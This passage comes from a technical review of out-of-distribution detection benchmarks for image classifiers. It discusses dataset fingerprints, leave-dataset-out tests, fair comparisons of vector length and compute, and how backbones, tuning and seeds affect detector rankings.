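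Guille-Escuret and colleagues therefore built CoComageNet-mono from 2,000 other COCO photographs. Apart from people, whom they ignored, each photograph contains objects of only one COCO class, which is one of the same 17. For example, a photograph of a person holding several bananas qualifies. Within each class, they preferred photographs in which the object fills more of the frame.

If the source explained the results, both sets should be about equally easy to detect. These are the AUROCs for the ViT:

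| Detector | Two or more known classes | One known class |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 71.9 | 53.2 |
| Maximum logit | 71.6 | 56.2 |
| ViM | 68.5 | 57.1 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| Mahalanobis, first block | 63.4 | 61.4 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 26.1 | 46.7 |

Maximum softmax probability scores 21.9 points above chance on the first set but only 3.2 above on the second, so most of its success must come from the second object. The all-layer Mahalanobis distance also passes the check, since its strange score of 26.1 moves almost to chance when the second object is removed.

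The Mahalanobis distance on the first block scores 61.4 on the control set, so nearly all of its apparent ability to detect multiple labels comes from COCO itself. Guille-Escuret and colleagues describe detection on the control set as near random for every method, which is too generous to this one. The last-layer version's score reflects both COCO and multiple labels, with 8.3 of its 13.4 points above chance also present on the control.

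The team balanced the classes in the control but not in the main set, so the two sets also differ in class balance. An AUROC near 50 also applies only to the score being tested, and a long statistic vector might still identify COCO photographs easily. The equivalent check for a probe is to train it to tell the two COCO sets apart, because recognising COCO doesn't help with that task.

### Leaving out whole datasets

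Holding back some images from each dataset, even with all versions of a photograph kept together, cannot expose a fingerprint, because the test images have it too. The test has to hold back whole datasets:

1. Collect several datasets for each type of shift and label every image with its type.
2. Set aside one dataset of each type and train the probe on the rest.
3. Measure accuracy on the datasets set aside, and separately on new images from the training datasets.
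4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

Here is an invented example with the smallest possible training set, one dataset for each of two types. The butterflies come from small files and look soft after enlargement, while the noisy cars are sharp. The probe learns to answer "new class" for soft images. The two datasets set aside, flowers and overexposed cars, come from mixed sources in which 30% of the images are soft. Each row has 100 test images:

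| Test images | True type | Answer "new class" | Answer "corruption" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | new class | 96 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Noisy cars | corruption | 5 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Flowers | new class | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Overexposed cars | corruption | 30 | 70 | 0.70 |

The probe's accuracy is about 0.96 on the familiar datasets and exactly 0.50, or chance, on the new ones. It gives the same mix of answers for flowers as for cars, so its answers carry no information about the shift type. Testing on the overexposed cars alone would have given a misleading 0.70, so each round has to leave out a dataset of every type.

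A drop may occur because the shift type has no common signature, rather than because the probe learned a dataset's fingerprint. For example, which of BROAD's two sets of synthetic images is easier to detect depends on the score. On a ResNet-50, ODIN has an AUROC of 44 for BigGAN and 79 for Stable Diffusion, while GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, has 76 and 55. To tell the two explanations apart, a benchmark can also apply a familiar transformation to an unfamiliar collection, such as by adding the same noise to photographs from another source. If the probe fails on these photographs, it has probably learned the source. If it fails only on new transformations, the type is probably too broad.

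### Equal processing and simple baselines

The resizing experiments showed that giving all images the same final size is not enough. A stricter procedure first shrinks every image to the smallest original size in the benchmark, then enlarges all of them in the same way and saves them with one JPEG setting. This still leaves some traces of earlier compression, and it can destroy the evidence of the shift itself. For instance, shrinking an image to 32 × 32 pixels may remove fine noise. The alternative is to give every family the same random mixture of sizes and compression settings. The traces remain, but the settings the benchmark adds no longer predict the family.

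The surface-feature baseline recommended earlier for probes can measure how much of the dataset fingerprint is left. Its inputs here would be a few simple numbers, such as average colour, contrast, sharpness and compressed file size. Average colour alone identified which of the three web collections an image came from 48.5% of the time, so the baseline may score well above chance. If it reaches 0.60 on a benchmark where the detector's probe reaches 0.62, the detector adds very little to what these simple features provide.

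Another useful baseline uses only small patches from the corners of each image. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes object-recognition datasets on which networks beat chance using background patches with nothing recognisable in them. The problem was worst in datasets photographed under controlled conditions.

### Crossed designs

The most thorough remedy is to build the benchmark so that class and appearance vary independently. Known and new classes come from the same collection, and every corruption applies to both:

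| | Unaltered | Noise | Blur | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | ID | covariate | covariate | covariate |
| New classes | semantic | both | both | both |

A probe can no longer use blur to detect a new class, because blur is equally common in both rows. For each image, the probe must predict both whether the class is new and which corruption is present, since a blurred butterfly has both kinds of shift. Leaving a cell out of training makes the test harder. A probe trained on blurred cars and clean butterflies, but no blurred butterflies, should still get both predictions right for a blurred butterfly.

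Software can add blur to any photograph, but it can't easily reproduce the effects of a different camera or a night-time scene. Those shifts require photographing the same things twice. For their PairCams collection, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes, each from the same angle with a smartphone and an older digital camera.

### When the fingerprint is the right signal

Some operators do want to recognise a source. A company with 40 cameras, one of which has a scratched lens, needs to know which images come from that camera. The probe's training data must therefore include that camera, and it doesn't matter whether the probe would recognise scratches on other lenses. Sensitivity to low-level traces can also help detect generated images, and Stojnić and colleagues found that it partly explains why some networks do this so well.

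The relevant test then uses later images from the same sources, but still needs a control. A fixed camera always shows the same car park, and a probe may detect the car park instead of the scratch. Ramos and colleagues faced a similar problem when they predicted camera makes from ordinary photographs, because people use different cameras for different subjects. They blanked out the central 95% of each image and kept each photographer's pictures in either the training or the test set. Some networks still predicted the make correctly more than 30% of the time, where chance was 11%. For the scratched lens, the company could compare images from the same camera before and after the damage. If the probe also flags the earlier images, it has learned the camera or the view and will keep raising alarms after someone replaces the lens.

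## Giving each detector the same amount of information

On ImageNet, DISC's probe received dozens of numbers per image, while the probe for each ordinary detector received one. DISC could score higher in such a comparison because its vector is longer, because the vector comes from a network that represents the OOD families more distinctly, or because its designers chose good statistics. Only the last reason would favor the detector's design.

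A longer vector can help even if every number in it is weak. Suppose two families are equally common, and every statistic has a variance of 1 and a mean that is 0.5 higher for one family than for the other. If the statistics are normally distributed, the best accuracy from one of them is 0.60. Ten independent statistics allow 0.79, and sixty allow 0.97. Correlation reduces this advantage. If every pair of statistics has correlation ρ within each family, n of them are worth only

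n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten statistics with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1, and the best accuracy stays at 0.60.

### How much the ten joined scores overlap

Jaziri and colleagues controlled for length with a joined vector of only ten numbers, while DISC's vector for ImageNet has at least forty, even without its texture and wavelet measures.

The ten numbers also overlap. Energy is an exact function of two of the other scores. At the usual temperature of 1,

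energy = −maxₖ fₖ + log maxₖ pₖ,

so a vector that already has the maximum logit and the maximum softmax probability gains no information from energy. When the classifier is confident, the last term is close to 0 and energy almost equals the maximum logit score. The two scores have the same average AUROC to four decimal places, 0.8187 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5059 on ImageNet. On individual ImageNet OOD sets, their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.016. Entropy and maximum softmax probability never differ by more than 0.031. The two versions of the Mahalanobis distance are within 0.02 of each other on every set except MNIST, where adding ODIN raises the AUROC from 0.643 to 0.763.

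Two scores with similar AUROCs aren't necessarily redundant, because they may misrank different images. Even highly correlated scores can be more informative together than alone. Suppose two scores have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and family B averages 0.25 higher than family A on one score and 0.25 lower on the other. Either score alone identifies the family 55% of the time, but the difference between them identifies it 96% of the time. The formula above doesn't apply here because it assumes that every statistic shifts by the same amount. Such small disagreements may help explain why the joined scores did so well on CIFAR-10. Retraining the probe without each score in turn would test for redundancy directly. Jaziri and colleagues did this for DISC's measures but not for the joined scores.

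### A closer match in length

The ablation on ImageNet allows a fairer comparison. A single DISC measure at ten noise levels gives about ten numbers, the same as the joined scores, if it gives one value per level. That is the natural reading for structural similarity and pixel error, which compare two images and return one number, but the paper does not list the vector lengths. The probe's accuracy was 0.503 with structural similarity alone, 0.391 with pixel error alone, and 0.337 with the joined scores.

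On this reading, vector length alone does not explain DISC's lead on ImageNet. The full vector beats the joined scores by 0.283, and structural similarity alone beats them by 0.166. The full vector adds the other 0.117 but uses several times as many numbers. Structural similarity was the best of the four measures tested this way, so 0.166 slightly overstates the lead from a single measure, but the weakest of the four also beat the joined scores.

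Ten numbers from a diffusion model are not always enough. In the team's comparison of histogram distances, histograms of edge orientations gave an accuracy of 0.27 to 0.28, and the third wavelet level gave 0.26 to 0.27. If these vectors also have one value per noise level, accuracy can range from 0.26 to 0.50 depending on the statistic, even with the same diffusion model and vector length.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier's ten joined scores reach an accuracy of 0.708, compared with 0.382 for pixel error at twenty noise levels, even though pixel error supplies about twenty numbers. One possible reason is that the CIFAR-10 classifier works on images at their original size, while the ImageNet classifier works on shrunken photographs.

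### Separating the backbone from the detector

Even with the length matched, the baselines use a classifier, whereas DISC uses a diffusion model and, for its perceptual distance, AlexNet. The choice of network can greatly affect the results. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, fitted the same kind of diffusion model to the features of several pretrained networks, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. On corrupted images, the AUROC was 0.98 with ResNet-50 features and 0.57 with DINOv2 features. On the new classes of CIFAR-100, it was 0.77 with ResNet-50 and 0.96 with DINOv2.

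Several controls that Jaziri and colleagues did not run would help to separate the effect of the network from that of the detector:

| Input to the probe | Length on CIFAR-10 | Length on ImageNet | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the classifier's logits | 10 | 1,000 | How much do scores such as energy discard? |
| Next-to-last-layer features | 640 | 2,048 | How much does the classifier's representation contain? |
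| Those features, cut to DISC's length | about 120 | about 60 | Do DISC's numbers beat the same quantity of ordinary features? |
| Distance to every class | 10 | 1,000 | How much does keeping only the nearest class discard? |

The logits determine four of the ten baseline scores: energy, entropy, maximum logit and maximum softmax probability. On CIFAR-10 there are also ten logits, so the logit vector is the same length as the joined scores without trimming.

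The features contain information that the logits lack. A classifier computes its logits from the features z as Wz + b, so moving z in a direction that W maps to zero doesn't change the logits. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, there are at least 1,048 independent directions of this kind. *CORE* (2026) splits the features into a part that affects the logits and a residual that does not, and finds that the residual helps separate ImageNet photographs from OOD images. If a probe did well on the features but badly on the logits, the classifier's last layer would be discarding useful information about the family.

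A probe on all 2,048 features would have a longer input than DISC, so the features need trimming. The simplest way is to pick a random subset, repeating this many times to average out lucky draws. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the features vary most, which depend on the data used to find them. Directions chosen from ID images alone may miss the unusual features of OOD images, which is why ViM measures what lies outside those directions. A fair test would therefore try PCA on the probe's training images as well as on ID images alone, and would also cut DISC's vector to ten numbers.

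If trimmed ResNet-50 features did as well as DISC on ImageNet, the weak results of the joined scores would come from how the scores compress the classifier's features, and naming these families would not require a diffusion model. If even the full features did much worse than DISC, DISC would probably be using information that the classifier lacks. Another possible reason is that a probe with 2,048 inputs needs more training images.

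Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, used size-matched controls of this kind for detection. Their method, PLUS, measures how unusual an image's features are within a 16-dimensional space chosen for its predicted class. The space is built from the 16 directions most active for that class in a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes features as combinations of a few learned directions. Replacing them with 16 random autoencoder directions removed essentially all the improvement on near-OOD images, and a random 16-dimensional space gave no improvement over an existing Mahalanobis method, so the improvement depended on which directions were chosen. PCA applied to each class was a stronger alternative than the random choices, but it was less consistent than PLUS across seven backbones.

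Keeping the distance to every class, instead of only the smallest, tests for another kind of information loss. Suppose a butterfly is at a distance of 30 from the average bird and 60 from the average ship, while a digit is at 60 from the bird and 30 from the ship. If every other class is further away, both images get a Mahalanobis score of 30, although the full list of distances separates them. The original Mahalanobis method also computes a distance at each of several layers and uses OOD examples to train a small classifier that combines them. Guille-Escuret and colleagues avoided this training by averaging across layers or using only one. The benchmark designer therefore partly decides whether such a method counts as a single-score detector.

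The probe for each type of input should also get the same number of tuning trials on the validation set, because settings tuned for a 60-number vector may not suit a single score.

### What other combined detectors achieve

Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined existing scores without using OOD data. They fitted a Gaussian mixture with ten components to the scores of correctly classified images from a held-out ImageNet set, then used the mixture's density at a new image's scores to judge whether the image was OOD. This can detect an unusual combination of scores even when each score is normal on its own. To limit redundancy, they kept only the scores that best detected the classifier's mistakes from each group that was highly correlated on ID images.

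On a ViT, the best mixture used eight scores and reached a mean AUROC of 84.4 over BROAD's five shift types, against 77.6 for the best single detector, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance. The advantage came mainly from avoiding bad failures. The best specialist for each shift type beat the mixture on novel classes, adversarial attacks and corruptions, and trailed it by less than a point on the other two. In the tuning experiment, going from one Gaussian to ten raised the AUROC only from 82.9 to 83.7, so most of the benefit came from treating the scores as a vector.

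The improvement was much smaller on a ResNet-50. The best mixture scored 73.9, compared with 71.9 for the best single detector, SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. The paper reports an improvement of 4.04 points, but that is relative to ReAct, which scored 69.8.

In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues combined 19 OOD measures for apps that identify species in photographs. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on labelled ID and OOD images. At a threshold that rejected about 1% of correctly classified images from iNaturalist 2018, the forest detected 83.3% of ImageNet photographs of things other than organisms, while maximum softmax probability detected 54.3%. On a model for Norwegian vertebrates, the forest detected 65.7% of photographs of vertebrates not found in Norway, and maximum softmax probability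 detected 28.7%.

This comparison gives the forest two advantages, more measures and OOD labels. The forest also trained on images from the same OOD collections used to test it, so some of the gain may come from recognising a dataset. A forest trained with the same labels on maximum softmax probability alone would show how much the other 18 measures contribute. Hogeweg and colleagues found that measures that performed poorly alone could be important in combination, which is a reason not to choose measures by their individual AUROCs. They also present the framework as a way to distinguish new species from unrelated images, but their main results measure only how many images it rejects.

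Combining more scores does not guarantee better detection. For example, multiplying a good score by random noise can make its ranking worse. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes a proposition that a product of scores separates ID from OOD data at least as well as the best score alone, but its simplified proof concerns differences between average scores, which do not determine the AUROC.

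An improvement from adding a score doesn't prove that the score is special, since adding any other score might have helped as much. Shin and Kim added their signal to 714 pairs of existing detectors, and near-OOD detection improved every time. Each pair plus the signal makes three scores, so the fair comparison is with a combination of three ordinary detectors. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) combined three scores from one classifier and, for this reason, also tested combinations of other existing detectors.

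### Choosing encoders from ID data

EncMin2L, Bhuyan's method, combines networks that respond to different shifts. It uses CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50, and fits diffusion models to two versions of each network's features, one raw and one rescaled. Two measurements on ID data predict what each of the six models will detect:

- The first is the share of the variation in log-likelihood that the ID classes explain. A high share suggests that the model will notice new classes.
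- The second is how far the average log-likelihood falls when the ID images are blurred and noisy. A large fall suggests that the model will notice corruption.

The fall was 4,171 for rescaled ResNet-50 features and 81 for rescaled DINOv2 features. Ranking the six models by this fall exactly matched their order on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The class-based measurement had a rank correlation of 0.77 with AUROC on CIFAR-100. These results are encouraging, but six models from three networks are a small sample. The corrupted test set also includes noise and blur, which gave the fall an advantage as a predictor. Bhuyan warns that the fall may not predict sensitivity to weather or sensor faults.

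Bhuyan also used ID data to measure redundancy. The two versions of one network's features had a rank correlation of about 0.92, compared with 0.17 to 0.39 between different networks. But the two versions still responded somewhat differently to OOD images, so correlation on ID data is an imperfect guide to redundancy.

To combine the models, EncMin2L converts each log-likelihood into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images with a log-likelihood at least as low. It takes the smaller p-value for each network, recalibrates it, and takes the smallest across the three networks. If the recalibrated p-values for a noisy car are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.001, the combined value is 0.001. Taking the smallest of several p-values increases false alarms. With three independent tests, at least one p-value falls below 0.05 for 14% of ID images, so the final threshold has to be about 0.017 to keep false alarms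 at 5%.

The obvious alternative is to join all 3,328 features and fit one model to them. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the results were:

| Detector | Parameters | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncMin2L | 285 million | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| One model on joined features | 647 million | 0.927 | 0.895 | 0.973 |

Both detectors use the same three networks, so the way they combine the information explains the difference. The joined model does worse on two of the three sets despite having more than twice as many parameters. But when a detector takes the minimum, a network that contributes little to detecting a shift can still add false alarms. Removing ResNet-50 from EncMin2L raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.951 to 0.963, although it lowered the AUROC on corrupted images from 0.961 to 0.834. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, EncMin2L's AUROC on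 house numbers was 0.806, compared with 0.881 for a nearest-neighbour distance on DINOv2 features.

Bhuyan measured only detection. Taking the minimum p-value loses the information about which network produced it, which might help to identify the shift. A simple test would be to give a probe all three p-values, a much shorter vector than DISC's.

### Accuracy against computing cost

Detectors with the same number of statistics can differ greatly in cost. A common unit is the forward pass, one run of an image through the classifier. The figures below are for the ViT on BROAD, and each cost includes the ordinary pass needed to classify the image:

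| Detector | Cost in forward passes | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 1.01 | 75.3 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 1.23 | 77.6 |
| Mixture of five cheap scores | 1.25 | 82.7 |
| ODIN | 3.22 | 71.4 |
| ViM | 3.64 | 72.4 |
| Mixture of eight scores | 11.53 | 84.4 |

The smaller mixture combines maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and two Mahalanobis distances. All five share one forward pass, so together they take hardly more compute than the Mahalanobis distance alone. The mixture achieves about three quarters of the larger mixture's gain over the best single detector. On a ResNet-50, it takes as much compute as 1.19 forward passes and scores 72.3, only 0.3 above SHE, which adds almost no compute to classification.

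These trade-offs are easier to see in a plot with resource use on a logarithmic horizontal axis and AUROC on the vertical axis. A line through the detectors that outperform every detector using fewer resources shows the best AUROC available at each level of resource use. Of the six detectors above, ODIN and ViM fall below the line. The same plot works for naming families, with supervised accuracy in place of AUROC. Hogeweg and colleagues point out that a system with many measures can drop the most resource-intensive ones, but advise checking that this doesn't harm detection of a particular OOD class. Separate plots for each family would reveal such losses.

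Jaziri and colleagues acknowledge that DISC needs more compute than ordinary detectors but give no running times. Its ten noise levels require at least ten passes through the diffusion model, which can't be compared one for one with classifier passes. The joined scores also take a lot of compute, because Monte Carlo dropout alone uses 30 passes to produce one of the ten numbers. The missing control, which would use ordinary features, would need the least compute because those features come from the same pass that classifies the image.

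A detector with adjustable parts can be plotted as a curve of accuracy against compute instead of a single point. For DISC on ImageNet, the curve would be almost flat at the high-compute end. Using all ten noise levels instead of the better five raises supervised accuracy by only 0.007, and it doubles the compute if compute grows in proportion to the number of levels.

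## Equal backbones, tuning and statistics

A ranking of detectors on the same test images can reverse when their backbone network changes. It can also depend on the data used to tune each detector and on the random seed of the training run. Matching vector length and compute does not remove any of these differences.

### Training recipes

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks' training recipes differed in data augmentation, adversarial training, pretraining and schedule. The eight OOD sets ranged from photographs of similar objects to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures.

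Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers also detect OOD inputs better, as many researchers assume, but only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level reached with the original training recipe. Below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, and most of the networks had been adversarially trained, which lowers accuracy. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, so accuracy was almost useless for predicting detection performance. These are averages over detectors that behaved very differently. ReAct did much worse on the most accurate networks, while GRAM hardly changed. Recipes such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, narrow the range of the top logits, so the scores of ID and OOD images overlap more.

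Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, saw the same effect on a smaller scale. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with six augmentation settings and tested seven detectors on house numbers. Their measure was detection accuracy at the best threshold, with chance at 50%. Energy scored 87.1% when the augmentation was cropping and padding, and 50.4% when it was MixUp. Maximum softmax probability scored 85.1% and 83.1%. Five different detectors came first in at least one of the six settings. (The classifier's own accuracy also varied, from 83.6% to 94.8%.)

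### Architecture and ID data

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that different detectors work best on convolutional networks and vision transformers. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest on near-OOD sets, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned transformers, most of the best detectors measured how badly a low-dimensional summary reconstructs an image's features.

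They relate these differences to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier's features to bunch tightly around their class means. Scores that use distances to class means or decision boundaries did better on more collapsed networks. The correlation between the collapse measurements and the detector rankings ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the training method.

Vision-language models such as CLIP need no training on the ID classes, because they compare an image with the class names directly. Detector rankings still do not carry over from one model or ID dataset to another, as De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) found in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*. They tested seven detectors with CLIP on 17 ID datasets, and every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of them. They separately compared the five detectors that need no outside word list across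 three models, and replacing only the model changed the winner in 7 of 13 ID settings. Few of these changes were near ties, since the winner had an estimated probability above 0.95 of being the true best in 33 of the 39 combinations of model and setting.

Their explanation uses the level of the logits, which is how high the top logit is, and the sharpness, which is how far the top logit stands above the average. A softmax score depends only on the sharpness, so it gives the same value for the logits 4, 1, 0 and 8, 5, 4 in the earlier example. With bird species as the ID classes, the level separates ID from OOD images almost perfectly, and maximum logit had an FPR95 of 2%, against 23% for a softmax score. On ImageNet the sharpness is more useful. De la Jara and colleagues therefore recommend retesting detectors whenever the model or the ID data changes, and reporting the worst dataset as well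 as the average.

### Small images in a classifier trained on large ones

Part of DISC's lead on ImageNet may come from shrinking the images to 64 × 64. Jaziri and colleagues ran the classifier-based detectors on a standard pretrained ResNet-50 without further training, and such networks normally receive 224 × 224 crops. A ResNet-50 halves the width of its input five times, so it turns a 224-pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of features and a 64-pixel image into a 2 × 2 grid. Objects also span 3.5 times fewer pixels in each direction than in training. If the team enlarged the images before classifying them, which the paper does not describe, the network received blurred images instead.

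In either case, the ID images have also undergone a covariate shift relative to the classifier's training data. If the classifier already has low confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs, its confidence can fall less on OOD ones. That would fit the average AUROCs of about 0.5 for energy and maximum softmax probability. The diffusion model avoids the problem because it is designed to work at 64 × 64.

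The cheapest check is to measure the classifier's accuracy on the shrunken ID images. If it is still close to the usual 76%, this explanation fails. If it is much lower, two more runs would show how much the mismatch matters:

| Classifier | Input size | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 64 × 64 | the published baselines |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 | the baselines under their normal conditions |
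| ResNet-50 retrained on small images | 64 × 64 | the baselines with the same pixels as DISC |

The second run gives the baselines more detail than DISC receives, so the third is the fairest comparison. If the accuracy of identifying the family from the ten joined scores rose from 0.337 to near DISC's 0.620 in the third run, most of DISC's lead would come from the input size.

### A backbone-equated protocol

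Comparisons between diffusion-based detectors have similar problems. One detector may use a diffusion model with more suitable training data, or make more passes through it. Even "step 100" can mean different amounts of noise in two models. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, designed a protocol that controls for these differences:

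1. Give every detector the same frozen diffusion model. The team repeated the comparison with two kinds, improved-diffusion, which has numbered noise steps, and EDM, which accepts any noise level.
2. Use the same preprocessing, the same ID images for fitting and the same test images.
3. Match the noise levels. If the noisy image is ax + bε, where ε is random noise, its log signal-to-noise ratio is λ = log(a²/b²). For a model with numbered steps, use the step with the closest λ and drop any duplicates. For EDM, set b/a to exp(−λ/2).
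4. Count the forward passes per image, plus any evaluations of the model's derivatives.
5. Fit each detector on ID data alone and compute an AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD sets.

At λ = 5, for example, b/a is 0.082, so the noise is about 8% as strong as the image. In one model with numbered steps, the closest step was 21, where λ is 5.03.

The team's own detector, CFS, adds a little noise to an image and makes one pass through the diffusion model. It summarises the activations in two internal layers and measures how far these summaries are from their ID averages. The other detectors use the model's output. MSMA measures the size of the predicted noise at several levels, DiffPath follows how the prediction changes between levels, and GEPC checks whether the prediction stays consistent when the image is flipped or rotated. DDPM-OOD measures reconstruction error from several starting points.

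The ID sets were CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces. Each faced the other two sets, CIFAR-100 and textures, for 12 pairs in all. The table gives the mean AUROC for diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and on faces:

| Detector | Passes per image | CIFAR-10, improved | CIFAR-10, EDM | Faces, improved | Faces, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| MSMA | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
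| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 |

The order is the same in all four columns, which is good evidence that it does not depend on one particular model. The gaps are much less stable, with MSMA leading GEPC by 0.176 in the first column and 0.022 in the second.

Even a shared backbone can favour some methods over others. In eight of the 12 pairs, the ID data are house numbers or faces, which the CIFAR-10 models were not trained on. This puts reconstruction methods at a disadvantage, because they assume that the model restores ID images best. With faces as ID and house numbers as OOD, DDPM-OOD had an AUROC of 0.059 on the improved-diffusion model, so it almost always scored a face as more OOD than a house number.

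However, the mismatch does not explain CFS's lead. On the four pairs with CIFAR-10 as ID, using the improved-diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, CFS has a mean AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for DiffPath, 0.61 for MSMA, 0.54 for GEPC and 0.41 for DDPM-OOD.

Earlier work reported an average of 0.945 for MSMA on the same 12 pairs, in a setup specific to each ID dataset. The drop to about 0.79 could come from the mismatched training data or from implementation changes, since Rouzoumka and colleagues adapted every baseline's code to their shared interface. They publish both figures, so readers can see how the detector performs under its own best conditions and under the same conditions as the other detectors.

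The number of passes also only approximates running time. With the improved-diffusion model, MSMA took 19.5 milliseconds per image and CFS took 3.2, a ratio of six instead of the expected ten. With EDM, the ratio was eleven.

The protocol measures only detection, but its first four steps would work equally well for identifying an input's OOD family. One could extract DISC's statistics and the internal activations used by CFS from the same diffusion model at the same noise levels, then train a probe on each.

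### What the tuning data contain

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as the cap on activations in ReAct or the size of the nudge in ODIN. In this invented example, detector A has two possible settings and detector B has none:

| | AUROC on new classes | AUROC on corruption | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first setting | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| A, second setting | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

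A team that tunes A only on new classes picks the first setting, and A loses to B on the mean. A team that tunes A on both shift types picks the second, and A wins. Both results are correct, but the first measures how well a detector tuned for new classes handles an unexpected type of shift, while the second measures how well it performs when its developers have examples of every type it will face.

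A team with only ID data cannot compute either AUROC, so it needs a substitute. CFS selects the two layers whose features vary a lot between ID images but little when the same image receives different noise. On the improved-diffusion model, the chosen pair had a mean AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.895 for the best pair in hindsight, so tuning without OOD data lowered the mean AUROC by less than 0.01.

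Another option is to fix a setting before any testing. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) measures how unusual an image's path through a network's layers is, and adds this measure to existing scores with a weight of 0.3 throughout. Adding it to one version of the Mahalanobis distance lowered FPR95 in 131 of 152 combinations of network and benchmark. The benefit depended on which network and score were combined. With a nearest-neighbour score, adding the measure lowered FPR95 by 21 points on one transformer and raised it by 0.8 on another.

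Post-hoc detectors work on an already trained network, but their settings may still be tuned on OOD data. Krumpl and colleagues define their task as detection without OOD samples for calibration, yet they chose the detectors' settings on a validation set with both ID and OOD images.

Default settings can also carry over earlier tuning, though less visibly. Jaziri and colleagues ran the baselines with the defaults of standard benchmark suites, calibrated ODIN on ID data and did no tuning for individual families. This treats the baselines alike, but the defaults may come from tuning on one kind of shift. OpenOOD, for example, tunes detectors on reserved images of new classes. Defaults chosen this way may work well for a new class such as butterflies but poorly for mirrored or noisy cars. DISC's designers, by contrast, selected its measures with several kinds of shift in mind, and they recommend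 choosing measures to suit the shifts that matter in an application. A fairer comparison would tune every detector, including DISC, on the same validation families and test it on others.

The same question arises when a program chooses the detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model that uses eight measurements of a classifier's neural collapse to recommend a shortlist of detectors. The model needs no OOD data for a new classifier, but it was trained on the results of OOD tests on earlier ones. When trained on one convolutional architecture and applied to another, it cut the average shortfall from the best possible detector by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single detector. The shortfall is calculated from only the best detector on the shortlist, which favors longer lists, and an operator would still have to choose from the list.

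### Training seeds and probe seeds

Two networks with the same architecture, data and recipe can still differ because training starts from random weights. Szyc and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 ResNet with different seeds. Its classification accuracy barely moved, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points around 92.7%, but detection of house numbers varied widely. They also kept one network fixed and drew new random samples of OOD images. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, and the range of ranks among seven detectors:

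| Detector | New training seed | Rank | New OOD sample | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 74.5 ± 13.3 | 2–7 | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.1 ± 6.5 | 3–7 | 84.6 ± 0.2 | 2–3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.8 ± 1.4 | 1–4 | 85.2 ± 0.2 | 2–3 |
| Maximum logit | 82.9 ± 1.5 | 1–5 | 82.4 ± 0.1 | 5 |
| Energy | 82.8 ± 1.5 | 2–6 | 82.2 ± 0.1 | 6 |

Resampling only the test images would make the ranking look almost certain, although a new training seed could overturn it. This instability depends on the OOD set. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, energy ranked first, maximum logit second and maximum softmax probability third for every seed.

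The baselines' standard deviations in the DISC experiment don't include this source of variation. Neither do those of Rouzoumka and colleagues, who kept the diffusion model fixed across repeated evaluations. CFS had a standard deviation of 0.00002 on the improved-diffusion model, but switching that model's training data from CIFAR-10 to faces changed the mean AUROC by 0.021.

For a probe, the two kinds of seed combine in a simple way. Suppose a team trains m backbones and r probes on each. If σ_b is the standard deviation between backbones and σ_p the standard deviation between probes on the same backbone, the standard error of the mean accuracy is

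√(σ_b²/m + σ_p²/(mr)).

Suppose the standard deviation is σ_b = 0.03 between backbones and σ_p = 0.01 between probes on the same backbone. Five probes on one backbone then give a standard error of 0.030, although an estimate based only on the spread of the five results would be 0.004. One probe on each of five backbones gives 0.014. Adding probes to a single backbone cannot reduce the standard error below 0.03.

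### Comparing detectors on the same images

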